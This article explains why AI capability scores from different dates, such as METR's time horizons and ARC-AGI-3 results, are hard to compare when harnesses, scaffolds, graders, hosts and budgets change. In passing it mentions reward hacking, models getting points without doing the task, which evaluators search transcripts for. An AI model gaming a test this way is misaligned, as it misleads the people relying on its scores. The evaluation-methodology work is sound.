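# Keeping AI evaluation results comparable over time when staff and tools change

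## What it takes to compare AI capability scores from different dates

A capability series is a set of scores that an organisation publishes over time to measure one quantity across successive AI models. The best known is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in which METR, a research non-profit, scores models released since 2019 on software tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rises from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. *Included benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists 59 tests that feed a single index, with scores for 264 models.

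METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is how long a skilled human needs to do the task. The time horizon indicates how difficult a task the model can manage, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

AI developers use these series in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to precautions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's series, notes that many developers have promised to base their precautions on measured capabilities. One developer, Anthropic, has a threshold for the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as met when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best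 sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the speed-up. Measuring these rates requires scores from different dates, so the threshold can't be applied unless those scores are comparable.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that acceleration with access to internal data. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Because the interval includes values both below and above a doubling, even a fairly modest measurement error could matter.

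Governments and forecasters are the other regular users. AISI tracks the pace of cyber capability to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that extrapolated METR's series from about five hours to a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026. A month later, the next model in the series had already reached about 12 hours. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers METR's series the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

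### One evaluation from task to published score

METR's procedure for scoring a model has many parts, beginning with the task suite, the set of tasks from which METR computes the score. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has an estimate of how long it takes a skilled human. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks, but only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times.

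Next the evaluators need access to the model, either from its developer or, if its weights are downloadable, from a hosting company. They then connect it to a harness, the software that runs a model on tasks, records what it does and passes the result to a grader. METR now uses Inspect, an open-source harness from AISI. The scaffold is the part of the harness that gives the model its prompts, tools and loop of actions, and the model and scaffold together make an agent. To pick a scaffold, METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, and it fixes failures that look spurious. Adjusting prompts, tools and budgets so that a model shows what it can do is called elicitation.

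The model then takes the full test, with six attempts per task, each limited in time and in tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). These limits also affect the score. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable, but acknowledges that this cap understates what recent models can do. METR's attempts should take about a day in theory, but infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair, so the whole process takes at least a week or two.

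A grader then marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For METR's tasks the grader is a program, and if it gives a score on a scale, a threshold based on human performance determines whether the attempt passes. The evaluators also search the transcripts, the full records of the attempts, for reward hacking, in which a model gets the points without doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, several people review them, and some attempts receive a new score. Finally, analysis code converts the passes and fails into a time horizon. Errors in this step can also shift the series. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published measurements.

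In this account, the setup is everything except the model. Where to draw the line between the two is partly a convention. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists much the same elements but treats tools, settings and token budgets as part of the system under evaluation. That makes sense for describing a single product, but in a series of evaluations, the effect of a bigger token budget could be mistaken for a more capable model. Separating the model from everything else is therefore more useful here.

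### Comparability and its neighbours

Two scores are comparable when we can attribute the difference between them to the models rather than the setup, within a stated error. Comparability is therefore a property of a pair of scores. A single score can be reproducible, reliable and valid by itself without being comparable to another.

Scores can be reproducible, meaning that the same run gives the same score, without being comparable. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited a public leaderboard for agents that change flight reservations for a simulated customer. A general-purpose scaffold trailed one written for the benchmark by 13 points. But the grader ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways. It had graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's episodes and 51% of the general one's, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded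 those too, under the benchmark's own rule, the two scaffolds tied on the pooled results. The original grades were still reproducible, since rerunning the grader on the 1,951 episodes it had originally graded returned the recorded result every time. The same problem arises between dates when a leaderboard lists a February and a July submission in one column although different grading code scored them.

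A reliable score barely changes when the measurement is repeated. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), where language models graded the work of other models, repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores, while the choice of grader explained 11 to 24% of it. A team that kept one grader would see steady scores and could easily miss how much they depended on that grader. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), three scores from the same grader for the same submission spanned 6 percentage points on average. Averaging repeated scores reduces that error, but it doesn't reduce the gap of about 9 points by which a submission scored higher when graded by the model that wrote it than by other models.

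Validity, the third related property, means that a score reflects the ability the evaluators intend to measure. Improving validity can make new scores incomparable with old ones. When METR revised its suite, it removed or repaired tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy routes to reward hacking, and it considers the new suite better. Under the new suite and harness together, the score for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks most such shifts came from changes to the tasks and from random noise, and accepts that the quantity it estimates has changed slightly. Both suites may be reasonable measures of software ability, but their scores are not comparable without an adjustment. Removing faulty items also changed results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong,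 Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the problems contain errors, and that removing them lifts DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among eleven models.

On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% under this rule, while blind guessing would yield 25%. Since every model faces the same rule, differences in score come from the models, though some of the difference is skill at following a format.

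An error shared by all the scores can make each one doubtful while barely changing the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human task times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. The doubling time could also change if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but there was no data to test for this bias. Equal increases in a score can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

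### Why two runs are too few

Suppose an evaluator scored an old model in an old setup and later scored a new model in a new setup. Write S(m,s) for the score of model m in setup s, with 1 for old and 2 for new. The published change splits as follows:

S(m2,s2) − S(m1,s1) = [S(m2,s2) − S(m1,s2)] + [S(m1,s2) − S(m1,s1)]

The first bracket compares the two models in the new setup, and the second compares the two setups on the old model. Both contain S(m1,s2), the old model's score in the new setup, which cancels when the brackets are added. The evaluator never measured this score, and the two published scores don't limit what it could be.

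Invented scores make this concrete.

| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 66 |
| New model | 62 | 70 |

Two runs give the evaluator only the old model's 60 in the old setup and the new model's 70 in the new one, a rise of 10 points. If the old model scored 60 in the new setup, the whole rise would be due to the new model. If it scored 70, none of the rise would be, and if it scored 75, the new model would be the weaker of the two. Repeating the same two runs would measure both scores more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the old model scores in the new setup.

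A third run, with the old model in the new setup, scores 66, so 4 points of the rise are attributed to the model and 6 to the setup. The evaluator could equally have run the new model in the old setup and got 62, which would attribute 2 points to the model and 8 to the setup. Both calculations are correct. The new setup adds 8 points to the new model's score but only 6 to the old model's, so the size of the model's gain depends on the setup used to measure it. Averaging the two gains and reporting 3 points would be a convention, and it would hide the fact that the new setup helps the new model more.

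Before retiring Vivaria, its earlier harness, METR ran the same models on the same tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and published the results. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 and 164 minutes. Sonnet's horizon was therefore 1.3 times as long as o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times as long in Inspect. Comparing o3's Vivaria score with Sonnet's Inspect score would give a factor of about 1.7, which doesn't match the gain in either harness. However, METR's 95% interval for Sonnet in Inspect runs from 71 to 437 minutes, and all four intervals overlap. These intervals overstate the uncertainty about the harness, because they allow for a new sample of tasks when both harnesses ran the same ones. Even so, the four figures alone do not establish that the gain differs between harnesses.

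The same model can get different scores on the same test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in settings but often cannot find the specific cause, because those who run benchmarks frequently don't report the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. A 10-point gap seems unusual for this test, since a separate check by Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own scores and the developers' for any of the top models it examined.

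Even so, the two-run design is common, often for good practical reasons. For *What a difference two years make* (2026), researchers had AI systems score one handwritten physics exam at different stages over two years, each time with the best model and workflow available to them. They state that their comparison does not separate the effect of the model from that of the improved workflow. A teacher can still use the results to see how much the model and workflow together have improved. That is too coarse for a capability series, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that forecasts built on scores from different scaffolds also mix the two effects without showing it.

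### How a setup comes to change

Evaluators change some parts of an evaluation on purpose. Task suites become less useful as models improve. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and AISI's longest cyber tasks no longer challenge the strongest models it has tested. Evaluators also move to new harnesses, raise budgets and repair graders. Such changes can alter the apparent pace of progress. For example, METR's January 2026 revision shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Because these changes are deliberate, evaluators know when they happened and can run an old model with both the old and new versions.

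Other parts change without anyone noticing, often because someone else controls them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes hosting companies that cut answers short, and one that never received the setting for how hard a model should reason, so all three levels performed alike. Epoch AI also found that hosts serve new models noticeably worse than established ones until they fix the early bugs. This is a problem for a series of scores because evaluators most want to test a new model in its first week. Software that evaluators control can also fail unnoticed. Liu describes how another agent benchmark's regrading command misread four files and rebuilt the simulated environment without the customer's tools. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the command raised no error.

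Some parts of an evaluation change when staff leave. Tasks and code stay on the server, but a sense of which failures are spurious, when elicitation has gone far enough or whether a flagged attempt really was reward hacking may be lost unless somebody wrote it down. The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues already lists two of its 26 authors under other employers, and only four of the 26 are among the eleven contributors to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Author lists do not show who made which judgement, or whether a successor would have made it differently. But knowledge can fail to be shared even within one project. Liu found that the leaderboard's team had removed duplicate log entries when preparing transcripts for its own analysis, while the code behind the published cost column still counted them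 twice. Liu sees this as the kind of inconsistency that arises when different people write the components at different times.

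## How far scores move when the harness changes

Several studies keep the model the same and change only the software around it. Most of them swap the scaffold, which many call the harness. A few change something else, such as the company that hosts the model or the rule for scoring crashed attempts.

### Scaffolds, prompts and hosts

Epoch AI compared scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports scores from about 55% to 72% across the three scaffolds in Epoch AI's chart. Noise could explain some of the 11- and 15-point gaps, but probably not all. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites earlier work in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged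 setup on this benchmark varied by up to 6 points.

Prompts seem to matter less, at least for simple tests. Evaluation libraries word the GPQA Diamond prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That 6-point range is about 12 of the test's 198 questions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same. Prompts may still have an effect of a few points, but this test is too small to show it.

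The widest gaps came from switching hosting companies. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and by The Decoder's reading of the chart, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at two of them and below 40% at two others. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, so a low score can mean that the host rejected requests. That makes sense for comparing hosts, but Epoch AI almost always clears such errors before publishing benchmark scores, so a gap of 40 points overstates the risk to its published series. The way a request reaches the model can still matter a lot. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one.

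### Telling a scaffold effect from a rerun

A comparison with one run per scaffold can't separate the scaffold's effect from chance. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically flipped 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Rerunning the same setup also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold was detectably better than another.

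One of their results shows how easily a single run can mislead. On a larger set of 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first round. In the second round, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which was statistically significant for that round alone. Over both rounds, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

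Some scaffold effects did hold up. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs with OpenCode, and 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set, though, its scores with those two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. Much of the difficulty comes from small test sets. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the evaluator would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five.

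*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 21 long single-cell biology tasks, with three attempts per task in each of two scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16 of 63 attempts in Claude Code and 13 of 63 in a scaffold called PI. GPT-5.4 passed 2 in OpenAI's Codex and 6 in PI. The other three models' totals differed by at most one pass, and for all five models the 95% intervals for the two scaffolds overlap. Diks and colleagues argue that these totals understate the effect, because each model's number of passes differed between scaffolds on 3 to 6 of the 21 tasks, even for GPT-5.5, which passed 10 attempts in both. But some of those counts would also change if the models made three more attempts per task in the same scaffold, so the differences don't establish a scaffold effect.

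*OfficePrism* (2026) compared ten models in five harnesses on business tasks, with two sets of tools. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses had a median of 8.6 points and a maximum of 15.4. Noise alone would produce a gap even if all five harnesses were equally good, because the highest of five noisy scores is always above the lowest.

Chance cannot explain the largest difference. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve reproducing published research from its code. GPT-5.4 solved 37 of them (94.9%) in Codex and 20 (51.3%) in CORE-Agent, a scaffold associated with the benchmark.

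### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR compared the Vivaria and Inspect harnesses by running o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models on the old task suite in both. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
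| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Some horizons were longer in Inspect and others shorter, and the changes mostly offset each other. On average (geometric mean), horizons were 6 to 7% shorter in Inspect.

METR also ran a paired test for each model to check whether the average per-task difference in success rate between the harnesses was distinguishable from zero. Because both harnesses ran the same tasks, differences in task difficulty cancel out. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR sees this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, but doesn't know why they did better with Vivaria's. Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant difference, even though its horizon moved by a third. Long horizons depend on a small number of long tasks, so a few different outcomes on those tasks can move the horizon a lot while barely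 changing the average success rate.

When METR compared scores by task instead of by model, it found that 51 tasks had higher average scores in Vivaria and 31 had higher scores in Inspect. Only three of these differences were statistically significant, no more than expected by chance, and METR saw no pattern in the outliers.

METR then ran three of the models in both harnesses on its new task suite. GPT-4o had a horizon of 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56 and 57, and o3 had 116 and 119. o3 no longer did better in Vivaria. This is the best support for METR's view that the harness explains only a relatively small share of the changes in its published horizons. However, the check left out the two newest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so it provides little evidence about the models that matter most for the current trend.

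METR also notes that the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals. This is a weak test because the intervals are wide enough to allow for a new sample of tasks. The interval for o3 in Vivaria runs from 49 to 171 minutes, so a harness that nearly halved o3's horizon would still have passed. The intervals also don't account for a change of harness, because METR calculates them by resampling tasks and runs with the same prompts and tools.

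### New releases of the same harness

Evaluators who keep the same harness still have to deal with its updates. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, followed five open-source coding scaffolds, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then ran 35 successive releases of one of them, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, though 50 tasks are too few to detect anything but a large change. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. That alone could lower scores under a fixed token budget, because attempts would run out of tokens sooner.

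*ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) ran four models in four releases of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, from March to June 2026. Each model attempted 68 workplace scenarios three times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score changed the most across releases, at 0.639, 0.614, 0.666 and 0.639 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model itself was unchanged, yet its score rose by 0.05 between the April and May releases and then returned to its March level in June. The largest gap between any two models in the same release was 0.04. The paper's tables give no intervals for these scores, so part of the movement may be chance.

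### How the software changes a score

**Tool format.** A model acts by writing a request, for example to run a command, in a format the scaffold can read. Models learn particular formats in training, and in an unfamiliar scaffold they may waste steps on requests that don't work. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the same models without fine-tuning varied much less. The choice of tools may affect a strong model less. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks.

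**Context handling.** A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long attempt exceeds that limit, the scaffold stops, drops the oldest text or summarises it. Context handling made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the model's difficulty largely to the harness discarding its private reasoning and cutting off the oldest part of the conversation.

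ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since measured a newer model both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves the reasoning and summarises long conversations. The gap is wider at the low reasoning setting, where the scores are 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize now publishes both results, and which one should count depends on what the series is for.

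**Timeouts.** An attempt that runs out of time usually fails, even if the model was making progress. Slow hosts and software installations also use up the time limit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, raised scores by 5 to 10 points, with most of the gain coming from a handful of tasks. A timed-out attempt can still pass if the grader checks the work, and 11.8% of them did in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses Terminal-Bench results. The weakest agents in that analysis timed out more often than they finished with a wrong answer, so a longer limit might help them more than it helps strong agents.

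**Token limits.** A cap on the length of a single response probably explains much of Qwen3.8-27B's poor results in OpenCode. In Claude Code, responses hit the cap in 52 attempts, and the scaffold prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do this. Thirty-four of its attempts ended with a truncated response, and 33 of those failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher cap, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase is consistent with the explanation but falls just short of statistical significance.

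**Failed runs.** When a crash or a fault at the host ends an attempt, the evaluator has to decide whether to count it as a wrong answer. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* shows how much that decision can affect results. In its preregistered comparison of five models in three scaffolds, on general-assistant tasks at two levels of difficulty, a software fault ended many of the Claude models' attempts, mainly in two of the scaffolds. With those attempts counted as wrong, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 14 points on the harder tasks and 13 on the easier ones. With them excluded, the gaps were 28 and 3 points. The two affected scaffolds were Opus's best on the harder tasks, so the fault had hidden part of their lead. On the easier tasks the third scaffold was ahead, and the fault had exaggerated its lead. The third scaffold also had different tools, so even the 28-point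 gap doesn't measure the effect of the action loop alone.

Leaving out failed runs is also risky, because the remaining attempts will be easier than the full test if crashes are more common on long, difficult tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* excluded about 27% of attempts as infrastructure failures. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI, for similar reasons, ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini. Depending on how a model would have done on the other 23, its score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 points.

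**Answer extraction.** On question-and-answer tests, the harness has to find the final answer in the model's text, typically by searching for a pattern. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two harnesses that gave the same model different scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because their prompts and scoring rules differed. The program that runs the model can also change the score, before any answer is extracted. Within a single harness, Llama-2-7B scored 61.5% on the trivia test TriviaQA with one such program and 7.0% with another, because the two programs prepared and generated text in incompatible ways.

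Zhao and colleagues found these cases in a study of 57 evaluation harnesses. They used language models, checked against human labels, to classify 16,560 problem reports and feature requests from users. The most common causes were missing features (24%), poor documentation (20%) and missing checks on inputs or results (17%). Code that runs normally but calculates the wrong result accounted for 8%. These errors are especially dangerous for a capability series because nothing crashes. One harness gave Llama 3.1 8B near-perfect scores for summarising text, and a user discovered the bug only by comparing the scores with published results. The true share is probably higher than 8%, since users can't report errors they haven't noticed. Only 8.8% of the harnesses could warn users that a score had dropped since an earlier run.

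### Hosted models that change under the same name

A hosting company can change a model, or the software that runs it, without changing the model's name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The researchers repeatedly send the letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so a statistical test compares their averages between periods.

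Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 models. Thirty-four of the changes involved open-weight models. Anyone can download a fixed copy of such a model, but a host may still change how it serves the model.

The method can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the host's hardware or software. It is also sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training, so many of the changes it detects might have no visible effect on a benchmark. It works only where the host reveals the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, hosts did so for 23% of the models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach. For the rest, an evaluator who reruns an old model in a new harness may have no easy way to confirm that it is still the same model.

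### Whether harness effects cancel

If every model runs in the same harness, it might seem that the harness can't affect the comparison. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and harnesses on medical tasks, splits scores in a way that makes it possible to test this idea. In its notation, the score of model m in harness h is

score = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is how far the model is above or below that average across harnesses, and β_h is the same for the harness across models. The interaction, γ_mh, is how much better or worse this particular pairing does than those averages predict. The last term, ε, is the variation between reruns. For two models in the same harness, the difference is

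(α_2 − α_1) + (γ_2h − γ_1h) + (ε_2 − ε_1)

The harness's average effect, β_h, cancels. The interactions cancel only if they are equal, meaning the harness raises or lowers both models' scores by the same amount.

Xiao's comparison of three harnesses suggests that they can be far from equal. All the scores below come from the same 68 scenarios.

| Model | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
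| Kimi K2.6 | 0.662 | 0.691 | 0.703 |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 0.641 | 0.609 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.643 | 0.674 | 0.602 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.639 | 0.596 | 0.642 |

Qwen scores 6 points higher than GLM when both models run in IronClaw, but 7 points lower when both run in NanoClaw.

These scores also lack intervals, but studies with formal tests have found that the effect differs by model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* rejected the hypothesis that scaffold effects are equal across models, however it treated failed runs. On their larger task set, Liu and Han rejected it when they compared OpenCode with Claude Code and with mini-SWE-agent. Between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, they found no clear evidence that the effect differed by model, and the average difference in scores was only 0.2 points. Whether the effect differs by model therefore depends on which harnesses are compared. In Nadgir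 and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, while GPT-5.4 solved about half. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, though at a higher reasoning setting.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated model and harness effects across many benchmarks, and the effects for its eight models spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as those for its four harnesses. This is good evidence that the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. But the analysis has no interaction term, so its harness effect is the β_h that cancels. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) addresses the question more directly by measuring how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models. Its reliability estimate is 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, the older version of the benchmark that Nadgir and colleagues revised, and only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing.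 The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from near zero to 0.58.

The interaction between model and harness can also affect a long series of scores. If it varies at random from model to model, it adds scatter around the trend. If newer models gain more from the harness than older ones did, the trend becomes too steep. The evidence is mixed on whether the interaction changes as models improve. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models' scores varied less across seven harnesses when the pass mark was 0.8, but not when a pass required full marks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the prediction was wrong on the harder tasks.

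METR's figures give a rough idea of how much a harness change could affect a trend. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 31-fold in Vivaria and 45-fold in Inspect. That is 5.0 doublings in Vivaria and 5.5 in Inspect, so the doubling time would be about 9% shorter in Inspect. An error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion that growth is rapid. But neighbouring models are separated by fewer doublings, so the harness could account for much of the apparent gain between them.

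## Keeping the setup fixed or using the best setup available

Harnesses help some models more than others, so an evaluator has to decide whether to give every model the same setup or find the best setup for each. The two approaches measure different quantities, and charts of AI progress often mix results from the two.

A fixed-setup score is what a model scores under conditions that the evaluator chose at the start of the series and has kept since. A best-setup score is the most that evaluators can get from the model with the tools and budget allowed at a stated date. With S(m,s) again for the score of model m in setup s, and s0 for the original setup,

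F(m) = S(m,s0)

B(m,t) = the highest S(m,s) over all setups s allowed at date t

Evaluators can keep the setup fixed to find out whether newer models are better than older ones, or use the best setup available to find out what someone could do with a model today. The second question matters more for decisions about precautions.

A score from the best setup available can rise while the model stays the same. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it completed all the levels in a harness that the chip maker Nvidia built. A better harness increases what people can do with an old model, which matters to a government worried about present risk, but it would be a mistake to chart that increase as model progress.

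Evaluators observe only the best result among the setups they tried, never B. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that result is a lower bound.

The definition also needs a rule about which setups are allowed. ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human moves. If that harness were allowed, every model's best-setup score on those games would be 100%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all of a provider's customers.

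### The case for a fixed setup

The argument for keeping the setup fixed is that a capability series is meant to compare models. If the evaluator keeps the setup constant, a change in setup can't explain a rise in scores.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, ARC Prize argues that scores from a tailored harness partly reflect the intelligence of the people who designed it. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. ARC Prize concludes that gains on games the designers have seen do not carry over to new ones. However, neither game was among the three that the researchers worked from, so the harness did carry over to one game it wasn't built around.

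Finally, ARC Prize assumed that a generally capable system should cope with a plain, unfamiliar interface. Human testers solved the games the first time they saw them, without instructions or tools. ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools.

The weak point of the argument is that a fixed setup may still help some models more than others.

### What a fixed harness leaves out

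A harness reflects how models worked when somebody wrote it. If later models depend on features it lacks, their scores will understate what they can do. The trend will then look flatter than it should, and models built for the older way of working will have an advantage.

OpenAI's example is compaction, its term for summarising a long conversation. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness used compaction to preserve relevant context. OpenAI concludes that a harness without compaction would understate what certain models can do. But OpenAI tested its own model on its own ranges, and it benefits from setups that show its models at their best. The result by itself is weak evidence about how other harnesses affect other models' performance.

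It has some support elsewhere. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to keep their private reasoning and to work from summaries when a conversation grows too long. Enabling these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI was again testing its own model, but ARC Prize, which doesn't sell models, later found a large effect in the same direction for GPT-6 Astra.

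A shared harness can also disadvantage some developers, even when all models are tested at the same time. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available in Claude's. If so, the models were not tested under equivalent conditions. Chollet acknowledges that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

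### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which carries their reasoning forward between moves. In the standard setup, it scored 70.3% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). When the series began in March, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

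| OpenAI model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores in the standard column rise steeply and are still rising, with 7.6 points between the last two models. The adapted column shows no trend, because both of its scores are at the ceiling. A chart of the best published score for each model would jump by 92 points at GPT-6 Astra and then go flat. TNW says that many outlets, including TNW itself, reported that jump by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

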